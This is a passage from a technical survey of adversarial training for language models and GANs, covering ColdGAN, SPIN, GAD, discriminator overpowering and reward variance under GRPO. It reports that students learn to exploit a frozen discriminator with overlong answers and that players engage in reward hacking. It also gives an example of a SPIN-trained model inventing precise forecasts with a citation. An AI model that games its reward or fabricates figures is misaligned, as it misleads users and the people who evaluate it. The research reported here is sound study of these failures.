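| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Temperatures 0, 1 and infinity | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The discriminator trained at temperature 0 scored the more random samples as more human than real human text. The one trained at temperature 1, as in an ordinary GAN, barely distinguished the generator's most likely output from human writing. This is a serious weakness because a summarization system normally delivers its most likely output. Training on a mixture of temperatures evened out the scores but made the discriminator less confident about human text.

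Ordinary sampling also makes the reward noisy. Scialom and colleagues cite an estimate that a 20-token sample at temperature 1 has a more than 99.9% chance of including a token from the unlikely tail of the distribution. One such token can ruin the text, so the reward rarely reflects how good the generator's better choices were.

Their solution, ColdGAN, samples at a low temperature and trains the discriminator on those same samples. To keep the generator's update correct, it reweights each sample:

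$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\hat\pi(y)}\,D(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator's normal distribution and $\hat\pi$ the low-temperature one. Suppose two outputs have probabilities of 80% and 20%, which a temperature of 0.5 changes to 94% and 6%. The common output then gets a weight of 0.85 and the rare one 3.4, so the rare one counts for more on the few occasions when it appears. For a given discriminator, the average update is the same as with normal sampling. The reward was as simple as possible, 1 if the discriminator judged the text human and 0 if not.

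Scialom and colleagues started from T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, and tested ColdGAN on writing questions and summarizing news. The scores measure overlap with human-written questions and summaries:

| Training | Questions (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| ColdGAN | 20.55 | 40.61 |

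Adversarial training with normal sampling made results worse, as in the earlier studies, but with cautious sampling it improved slightly on maximum likelihood. The gains were also small with BART, a larger model, at 0.37 points for questions and 0.22 for summaries. On unprompted news text, the best ColdGANs beat maximum likelihood across the whole temperature sweep, which Scialom and colleagues believed no GAN had done before. They measured this with BLEU and Self-BLEU, so the result is weak evidence about meaning.

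The improvement in question writing was larger for longer questions, which fits the idea that ColdGAN reduces exposure bias. Human raters scored ColdGAN's questions 4.36 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.80 for maximum likelihood and 3.66 for questions written by people. A generator that imitates people more closely should score closer to 3.66, so ColdGAN's had apparently learned to write more formally than people do. Raters also found its questions slightly harder to answer from the text, at 4.01 against 4.11.

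### Cooperation between generator and discriminator

*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) presents SelfGAN, which trains the generator without a reward. The generator and discriminator produce text together, and the generator then trains on that text by maximum likelihood. The discriminator trains to tell the jointly produced text from human text, and the process repeats.

In the most elaborate version, the generator and discriminator write together by tree search, the method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. The generator proposes likely next tokens, the discriminator scores the partial texts, and the search spends more time on the promising ones. The search can abandon a beginning that turns out badly, whereas a program that writes from left to right can't change its earlier choices. The generator always gets a complete text to imitate, so training doesn't rely on a noisy policy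 gradient, and a low score for every sample no longer stops the learning.

*To Beam Or Not To Beam* reports that SelfGAN outperformed maximum likelihood on question generation and summarization. The evaluation included a separate discriminator, used in neither training nor generation, to detect generators that had only learned to score well with their own discriminator. SelfGAN took much longer to train, however. On four graphics processors, training for summarization took 26 hours, compared with 2 for maximum likelihood, and training for question generation took 6 hours instead of half an hour.

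*Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) developed the same idea further and proved that its version converges, under conditions that ordinary text GANs don't meet. It also reported state-of-the-art results on two tasks. SelfGAN's gains, like TextGAIL's clearest ones, came on tasks with a prompt, where a discriminator can compare the output with the material it should be based on.

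## Discriminators built from large language models

By 2024, developers had chatbots that already wrote fluently and wanted to improve them with a limited supply of good example answers. Two methods revived the discriminator for this purpose. SPIN uses a language model as its own discriminator, while generative adversarial distillation (GAD) trains a second language model as the discriminator alongside the first.

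### SPIN: one model in both roles

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started with a chatbot already trained by supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum-likelihood training on example answers. Its answers were still noticeably worse than the examples. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses this gap as a training signal. In each round, the previous version of the model, $p_t$, answers the prompts in the dataset, and the new version learns to tell those answers from the examples.

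The derivation begins with a separate referee and player. The referee $f$ receives an example answer $y$ and an answer $y'$ from $p_t$ to the same prompt $x$, and trains to score the example higher:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

Since $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the loss that reward models use. The player then maximizes the referee's score, minus a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from $p_t$. As with any such penalty, the exact solution is

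$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(f(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

Solving for $f$ gives $\lambda\log\big(p(y\mid x)/p_t(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels because the referee's loss contains only differences between scores. Chen and colleagues therefore restricted the referee to scores of this form, with the model they were training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p$:

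$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

An answer's score now measures how much more likely the new model makes it than the old one did. A network that minimizes this loss is both the best referee of its kind and the best player against that referee, so training needs no second network or policy gradient. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the new model doubles the probability of the example and halves that of the old answer, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\lambda=1$.

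The formula is the same as in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. DPO needs someone to mark the better answer in each pair, whereas SPIN assumes the example is always better.

### Why SPIN stops at the data

Suppose the old model matches the data exactly. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so for any new model, a gap of $z$ between their scores is as likely as a gap of $-z$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0) = \log 2$. Keeping the old model gives a loss of exactly $\log 2$, so no change to the model can reduce the loss.

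If the old model does not match the data, there is something to gain. A pairwise referee's best score is the log density ratio, up to a constant. Setting SPIN's score equal to that gives the next model:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The model stops changing ($p_{t+1}=p_t$) only when it matches the data distribution ($p_t=p_{\text{data}}$). Each update raises the probability of answers the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of those it gives too often.

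Chen and colleagues proved that the data distribution is a fixed point, which is weaker than proving that the rounds converge to it. Suppose a model answers a coin-toss question "heads" 90% of the time, while the examples are split evenly. With $\lambda=1$, one round brings the model to an even split. With $\lambda=5$, one round raises the share of "tails" only from 10% to 15%. With $\lambda=0.5$, the model overshoots to 90% "tails", and the next round returns it to 90% "heads". Smaller values overshoot further. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in every round but the last, when they raised it to 5. They trained for only two passes over the data at a low learning rate, so the model presumably stopped far short of the exact solution, which at 0.1 would have overshot badly.

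The loss is also closely linked to maximum likelihood. At the start of a round, the expected gradient from the model's own answers is zero, because $\nabla\log p_\theta$ averages to zero over a model's own outputs. This leaves the maximum-likelihood gradient multiplied by $\lambda/2$. SPIN departs from supervised training only in later steps, when it lowers the probability of the old answers and gives less weight to pairs it has already separated, so any advantage over supervised training has to come from those steps.

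### SPIN's results

The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, a version of Mistral-7B that had trained on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. SPIN reused 50,000 of the same prompts and added no new examples. From the second round on, it also kept the generated answers from the round before. Chen and colleagues tested the model on six standard benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects):

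| Model | Average of six | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 58.14 | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 |
| One more supervised epoch | 57.23 | 44.39 | 25.85 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 |
| DPO with 62,000 GPT-4 comparisons | 61.31 | 55.19 | 33.43 | 58.52 |

SPIN raised the average benchmark score by 5 points, while more supervised training on the same examples lowered it. The gain per round shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. Generating new answers each round mattered, because training for longer on the first round's answers never reached the second round's scores. Most of the improvement was in truthfulness and mathematics, and the MMLU score fell slightly.

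Chen and colleagues describe the examples as human-written, but they also say that OpenAI's Turbo models produced the UltraChat dialogues. The experiment therefore shows a model getting closer to the text of a stronger chatbot rather than learning from people, though the result is still useful.

One of their sample prompts asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with growth nearby. The example answer says that the chatbot has no access to the latest data and suggests where to look. The model's answers after the first two rounds also began with a disclaimer that it had no current data. After the third round, its answer still copied the example's disclaimer, but then gave growth forecasts to a tenth of a percentage point, citing a 2019 report.

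### Where SPIN goes wrong

SPIN's target is fixed, so even perfect training can't make the model better than its examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Later papers found that SPIN can also have problems while the model is still well below that limit.

Zeng and colleagues ran two rounds of SPIN on a similar Mistral chatbot. Its score on MT-Bench, which is out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. They also trained a separate reward model on the same kind of pairs, teaching it to prefer the examples to the chatbot's own answers, and used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. That version scored 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. This is a single comparison, and Chen and colleagues' own model improved on MT-Bench for three rounds, so the collapse isn't inevitable, but it shows that merging the generator and discriminator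 roles can make training less stable.

Part of the problem is that SPIN's score is relative. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found that the example answers could score higher than the model's own answers and still be less likely to appear. Suppose the old model gives an example a probability of 0.001 and its own answer 0.01. The new model lowers the example to 0.0005 and the old model's answer to 0.001. The gap between the scores has grown, so the loss has fallen, but the example is now half as likely as before. The lost probability has gone to other answers that were not included in the comparison.

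Wang and colleagues identified a second problem at the end of training. If the model's answer is identical to the example, the two terms in the loss cancel whatever the new model does, so the pair provides no guidance. Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, $y_0$, from the model as it was before any self-play:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y')\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y')-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0)\big)\big]$$

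The second term still provides a comparison when $y$ and $y'$ match. The formula also drops the division by the old model's probabilities, so a higher score always means a more likely answer. Wang and colleagues report that T-SPIN with a quarter of the examples matched or beat supervised training on the full set. *SPACE* (2025) seeks stability differently, by treating real and generated answers separately instead of optimizing the gap between them.

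SPIN's scores also have no upper limit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, place SPIN in the same family as GAIL and suggest that the lack of a limit is dangerous when the generated answer is at least as good as the example. The loss still rewards the model for driving the two scores apart, so the model can overfit to a meaningless distinction. They add a penalty on squared scores, which keeps the optimal score within fixed bounds.

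TPAW, the method in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses answers from the model's last three versions in each round and computes scores relative to each version. When an example is no more likely than it was under an old version, TPAW multiplies its score by 6, which makes the loss push the score back up. Without this correction, the examples' scores fell steadily during the fourth round and stayed negative, which means training was making the model less likely to produce the examples it was meant to imitate.

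The same paper reports smaller gains from SPIN. On the six benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had used, four rounds of SPIN raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 63.93 to 64.88, with nearly all of the gain in the first round. TPAW peaked at 66.14 in the third round and slipped to 65.77 in the fourth. In tests on mathematics, removing the past versions lowered TPAW's scores the most, but using more than three made results slightly worse because the earliest versions wrote weak answers. Like SPIN, TPAW is limited by the quality of its examples.

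### GAD: a separate discriminator

Chi and colleagues wanted small models to learn from GPT-5-Chat, but outsiders can collect only its answers, not the probabilities behind them. The usual approach is supervised training on the collected text. Their method, GAD, still uses that text, but it trains the small model, the student, on its own answers, which a discriminator scores.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student and, like a reward model, outputs a single score, $D$. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers, $y_1,\dots,y_8$, and the discriminator compares each one with the same answer from the teacher, $y_T$:

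$$L_D=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_i)\big)$$

Training goes as follows:

1. For one epoch, the student trains on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, while the discriminator practices telling the two models' answers apart.
2. For each new batch of prompts, the student samples its eight answers at a temperature of 0.8.
3. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the student, with a KL penalty.
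4. The discriminator takes a training step on the same answers.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more epochs.

The structure is close to SeqGAN's, but each answer gets a single score and there are no rollouts. Chi and colleagues trained for about 2,400 steps on 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, took about 30 hours to train on 16 high-end processors.

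To evaluate the students, Chi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write a reference answer to each test prompt and then rate the student's answer against it. These are the scores on 500 held-out conversations, with the average length of an answer in tokens after each score:

| Student | Before training | Supervised | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
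| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |

The teacher scored 51.7 with an average of 329 tokens. GAD beat supervised training for every student, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The difference was often larger on other kinds of prompts. On Dolly, a separate set of instructions, for example, supervised training reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. With a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-14B, GAD won seven of eight comparisons, but by smaller margins.

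### How far to trust GAD's scores

The 14-billion-parameter student scored higher than its teacher. A perfect imitation would have tied, so the judge, GPT-4o, must have rewarded something other than resemblance to the teacher. Length is a likely explanation, because GAD's answers were about a third longer than the teacher's and GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. Chi and colleagues say that GAD preserves the student's original answer lengths, but in the table it made every model's answers longer.

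Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which version of each model to report. They saved a copy every 50 steps and selected the one with the highest score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. They selected the supervised models in the same way, so this doesn't favor GAD by design, but a quirk in GPT-4o's scoring would affect both the selection and the final score.

The human evaluation is better evidence. People compared answers from three of the GAD students with answers from the same models before training and after supervised training. In almost all comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30%. Human raters may also like longer answers, but the gains are not limited to GPT-4o's scores.

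Chi and colleagues also measured how many short word sequences the students shared with the teacher. The supervised student shared more than the GAD student, yet scored lower. The researchers conclude that the supervised student copies the teacher's phrasing, while the GAD student picks up its broader style. These tests, like the early text-GAN evaluations, don't measure variety. Caccia and colleagues' findings are a reason to also test the supervised student at temperatures below 0.8.

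### Freezing the discriminator

GAD's most useful experiment for understanding learned referees compares a discriminator that keeps learning with a frozen one. To make the frozen one, Chi and colleagues gave the student one epoch of supervised training, then held it fixed while they trained the discriminator on the student's answers for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores, as with an ordinary reward model.

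After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. With the co-trained discriminator, Chi and colleagues saw no such failure over thousands of steps.

The frozen discriminator had been trained on real examples from the same teacher, but this did not protect it. The student answers in its training data were about as long as the teacher's, so it probably never had to learn that an answer could be too long, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. A co-trained discriminator would be trained on overlong answers as soon as they appeared, paired with normal ones from the teacher, and could learn to score them lower.

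This is one comparison with one visible symptom, and a discriminator that keeps learning could still have blind spots that don't affect length. Two follow-ups from September 2026 address other weaknesses. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* concerns how scores become GRPO advantages, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* keeps training the discriminator on the student's older answers.

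### Warm-up, loss and size

Chi and colleagues also varied parts of the method one at a time. The last column averages the scores on three other sets of prompts:

| Student and setup | Chatbot conversations | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7B, GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B, no warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B, no warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
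| 7B, 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3B, supervised only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3B, GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B, real-or-fake loss instead of pairs | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B, 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up eliminated GAD's advantage. Chi and colleagues attribute this to an untrained discriminator being unable to give useful feedback to a student that had already warmed up. Skipping the student's warm-up did less harm. They attribute that drop to the discriminator telling student from teacher too easily at first, but the student had also missed an epoch of direct training on the teacher's text, which alone could have lowered its score.

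The student without a warm-up still beat supervised training. It learned about the teacher's answers only through the discriminator, with no maximum-likelihood training on them. Almost all text GANs before 2019 needed such training. But the student was already a capable chatbot, so it was adjusting its behavior rather than learning to write.

A discriminator with twice the parameters didn't improve the results, which suggests that the main problem wasn't a referee too weak to recognize good answers. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two models need to be evenly matched. However, the differences for the 7-billion-parameter student are small, and Chi and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

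### A discriminator that also learns from correct answers

GAD's discriminator has no direct way to learn whether an answer is right. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds that information for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The player writes out its reasoning, which a program cuts into slices of about 320 tokens. The discriminator gives each slice a 1 if it judges the reasoning sound and a 0 if it doesn't. The player's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. If three of four slices are judged sound, a solution gets 1.75 with a right answer and 0.75 with a wrong one, so rewards can differ usefully even among failed attempts.

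The discriminator has two rewards of its own. The first is the 2014 GAN objective, which it earns by telling slices of reference solutions from slices of the player's solutions. The second, weighted half as much, it earns when its verdicts match the correctness of the final answer. Before joint training, it also learns from about 10% of the dataset's solutions, which an OpenAI model had labeled slice by slice.

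Both rewards are imperfect guides to sound reasoning. A valid step in the player's own style counts as "generated", and a valid step in a solution that later goes wrong counts against the discriminator if it approves it. Liu and colleagues describe the second signal as noisy and found that the two work better together. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter player with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

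| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Correct answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| + ordinary model as a fixed critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| + fixed discriminator, after training on labeled slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| + co-trained, agreement reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| + co-trained, GAN reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| + co-trained, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

On the 2024 AIME problems, the fixed discriminator adds 2.3 points to ordinary reinforcement learning, and letting it learn adds another 2.7. An off-the-shelf critic adds almost nothing. Each edition of the exam has only 30 problems, so one point equals 0.3 problems. For their main results, Liu and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three training runs and ten samples from each.

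The fixed discriminator did not cause the breakdown that GAD's frozen one did. The reward for a correct answer may explain the difference, because the player can't get it just by writing plausible text. But training also lasted only 400 steps and the tasks were different, so the two experiments don't establish the cause. In another test, Liu and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, stopped each solution after three slices and trained on the discriminator's verdicts alone. The player scored 57.7 on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3 after 16 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning.

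They also used the method purely for imitation, with a discriminator that learned to recognize the reasoning style of Google's Gemini. Human experts could tell the player's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterward, which is close to guessing.

### What changed since 2017

SeqGAN and its successors mostly lost to maximum likelihood, while GAD beat it with a similar setup. Several differences could account for this, but few of them have a direct test behind them:

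| Feature of GAD | In early text GANs? | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained player and referee | No | No test in GAD that isolates it |
| A prompt for every answer | Rarely | TextGAIL's clearest gains came on tasks with prompts |
| Pairwise comparison | In RelGAN | Tested, worth 1.0 to 1.5 points |
| Baseline from a group of answers | In MaliGAN, in a similar form | No direct test |
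| KL penalty | No, though LeakGAN mixed in likelihood training | No direct test |
| Warm-up for both models | Yes | Tested, and removing either hurts |
| Referee that keeps learning | Yes | Tested, and freezing it fails |

Early text GANs already had most of the features that Chi and colleagues tested, so those features can't explain why the results improved. Pretraining is the most likely explanation. A pretrained player writes good answers often enough for a score to reinforce them, and a pretrained referee can judge more than surface patterns. Wu and colleagues' experiments with TextGAIL support this, but they also suggest that pretraining isn't enough unless the size of each policy update is limited, as it also is in GRPO.

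Prompts plausibly help too. They give the referee something to check an answer against, and they let it compare two answers to the same question, so differences in topic don't obscure differences in quality. The KL penalty is less likely to have helped. At GAD's weight of 0.001, scoring 0.01 higher than another answer is enough to outweigh odds of more than 20,000 to 1 against an answer in the reference model, so the penalty can't have restrained the student much.

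The task has also become easier. SeqGAN had to learn a whole distribution of sentences from a discriminator, and researchers who criticized it tested whether it had. GAD starts with a model that already answers questions and has to improve each answer. Nobody has checked whether it reproduces the full range of answers GPT-5-Chat would give.

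## Discriminator overpowering: scores that stop teaching

In practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. In theory, it would be ideal to train the discriminator to completion before every generator update, because a better discriminator estimates the generator's distance from the data more accurately. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained why the updates get worse in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, and most of the standard remedies follow from their analysis.

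### Why a perfect discriminator exists

In the 2014 theory, an optimal discriminator's loss levels off at a value that depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When Arjovsky and Bottou trained discriminators to convergence, the loss went to zero. That can happen only if the divergence is at its maximum, $\log 2$, as if the distributions of real and generated images did not overlap.

Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values. Its outputs can fill at most a 100-dimensional sheet in a 12,288-dimensional space. Real photographs probably lie on a thin sheet too, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Two such sheets generally meet in a region of even lower dimension, as two curves drawn on paper cross at isolated points. The chance that an image lands exactly in that region is zero, so some discriminator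 can give every real image a 1 and every generated image a 0.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that this perfect discriminator is also flat around almost every real and generated image. Changing a generated image slightly leaves its score at 0, so the score doesn't indicate which change would help. This is true however close together the sheets are. Even if the generated images looked nearly perfect, both KL divergences would be infinite.

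*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reaches a similar result without assuming thin sheets. Two finite sets of samples from continuous distributions have no items in common, with probability 1, even if the distributions are identical. Training on a fixed dataset therefore pushes the discriminator toward separating the two sets perfectly, however good the generator is. Text is discrete, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but two models will hardly ever write the same 300-word answer.

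### Two losses, two failures

With the original loss, $\log(1-D)$, the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches a perfect one. If the discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of perfect in both its values and its slopes, the gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ depends only on the generator.

The non-saturating loss has a different problem. Its gradient is the slope of $D$ divided by $D$, and near a perfect discriminator both are close to zero, so their ratio depends mostly on the discriminator's errors. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if the errors in the slope and in $D$ are independent random noise, the ratio has infinite variance and averaging over more samples doesn't help, though they acknowledged that independence is too strong an assumption.

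A small example shows both failures. Suppose all the real data sit at 0 on a line, the generator's only output is 1, and bell-curve noise of width $\sigma$ blurs both. The optimal discriminator's logit at position $x$ is then $(\tfrac12-x)/\sigma^2$, which gives these values at the generator's output:

| Noise width | $D$ | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
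| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | $2\times10^{-22}$ | $2\times10^{-20}$ | 100 |

The generator is equally far from the data in every row. As the noise shrinks, the discriminator becomes more certain, and one gradient vanishes while the other explodes.

Arjovsky and Bottou also measured this on a real network. They trained a DCGAN, a standard image GAN of the time, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze each generator, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were very good. With the original loss, the gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier except when the generator had already converged, and updating the generator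 with these gradients made its images clearly worse.

Ordinary GAN training rarely gets this far because it updates the generator after every one or two discriminator updates. The experiment shows what happens without such frequent generator updates.

### Remedies for image GANs

The crudest remedy is to limit the number of discriminator updates. This keeps the discriminator from becoming perfect, but it also leaves the density ratio poorly estimated, and researchers have to find the right balance by trial and error. Five discriminator updates per generator update ruined ScratchGAN but worked for the Wasserstein GAN, and GAD needed a warm-up for both its generator and its discriminator.

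Adding noise addresses the cause by making the two distributions overlap, as in the first row of the table. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to the real and generated images before the discriminator sees them, then gradually reducing it. They showed that the gradient then pulls each generated image toward nearby real ones and away from areas crowded with generated images. The generator's updates have to use noisy images too. Otherwise, the discriminator can miss errors that lie exactly on the generator's thin sheet, and the generator can get good scores with meaningless images.

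The Wasserstein critic avoids flat regions by limiting the slope of the score instead. In the example on the line, without any noise, the best critic has a slope of size 1 all the way from the generator's output to the data, and further training doesn't flatten it. The difficulty is enforcing the limit. WGAN-GP, a 2017 successor, replaced the original weight clipping with a gradient penalty:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1\big)^2\Big]$$

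where the points $\hat x$ lie between real and generated samples. Spectral normalization enforces the limit through the weights. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input. No layer can then magnify a difference between two inputs, so with standard activation functions the whole network can't either. The penalty restrains the critic only near the points it samples, whereas spectral normalization applies everywhere.

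WGAN-GP's penalty has a drawback near the end of training. It still encourages a slope of 1 when the generator already matches the data, which pushes the generator away from the solution. Zero-centered penalties favor a slope of 0 instead, on real data ($R_1$) or generated data ($R_2$):

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$$

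Here $D$ is the raw score, before conversion to a probability. Earlier work showed that $R_1$ and $R_2$ approximate adding noise to the real and generated data, so they act roughly like the noise remedy, even though they penalize slopes and the problem is flat scores. In theory, a discriminator could still escape the penalty by being flat at every sample and jumping in between.

R3GAN, a modern baseline, keeps both of these penalties. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) built it by removing the tricks from StyleGAN2, a leading face generator. R3GAN combines the penalties with the relativistic loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one, much as GAD's discriminator compares answers in pairs. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) had already found that this loss with a gradient penalty produced better images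 than WGAN-GP while using only one discriminator update per generator update.

R3GAN needed both penalties. On a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, training with $R_1$ alone diverged at every penalty strength from 0.1 to 100, and the discriminator's slope on generated images exploded each time. Training with both penalties was stable. On faces, R3GAN reached a Fréchet distance of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 at the same network capacity. It needs no Wasserstein distance, spectral normalization or normalization layers. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN with both penalties to generate images of embryos.

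### When only scores come back

These remedies control how the score changes between one image and a slightly different one. Policy gradient updates instead depend on differences between the scores of separate answers, so even a perfectly smooth referee can be useless for training a language model. If all the model's answers, or all its tokens, get the same score, the expected update is zero.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful spread of scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time policy gradient takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the bound ten times longer.

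They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. To get a perfectly accurate referee with little spread, they squeezed the true scores together without changing their order. They also trained ordinary reward models on different mixtures of data. Some of the referees compare as follows, after putting all of them on a common scale:

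| Referee | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the player's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the player's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The player's true reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed referee than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even beat training on the true reward. Across all the referees, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the player's answers. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse as the player started reward hacking.

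*Neural Text Generation* (2018) had reported a similar effect in text GANs. Two discriminators that ranked sentences identically could train a generator at very different speeds, depending on how far apart each one scored the sentences.

### Flat groups and GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation appears to solve this problem. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, the same advantages that scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2 would produce.

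But the division also amplifies noise. Suppose that scoring the same four answers again changes the scores by −0.01, +0.01, +0.01 and −0.01. The close group becomes 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99, with advantages of 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. The first answer loses its whole reward to the second, and the fourth now gets the full penalty. In the widely spaced group, the same errors change no advantage by more than about 0.015. Closely spaced scores would do no harm under GRPO if they were free of noise, but noisy ones produce full-sized updates in nearly random directions unless all the scores in a group are exactly equal.

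*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and blames it for reward hacking in image generators. The harm it does varies. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains a recommendation model, the reward for an item is the share of people who named it, and an item named by one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. In one run, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Dividing by the whole batch's spread instead of each group's kept that model improving. But another model trained normally with per-group division once the method also controlled output length, so the paper treats the first model's divergence as the worst case.

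### GAD's reward groups

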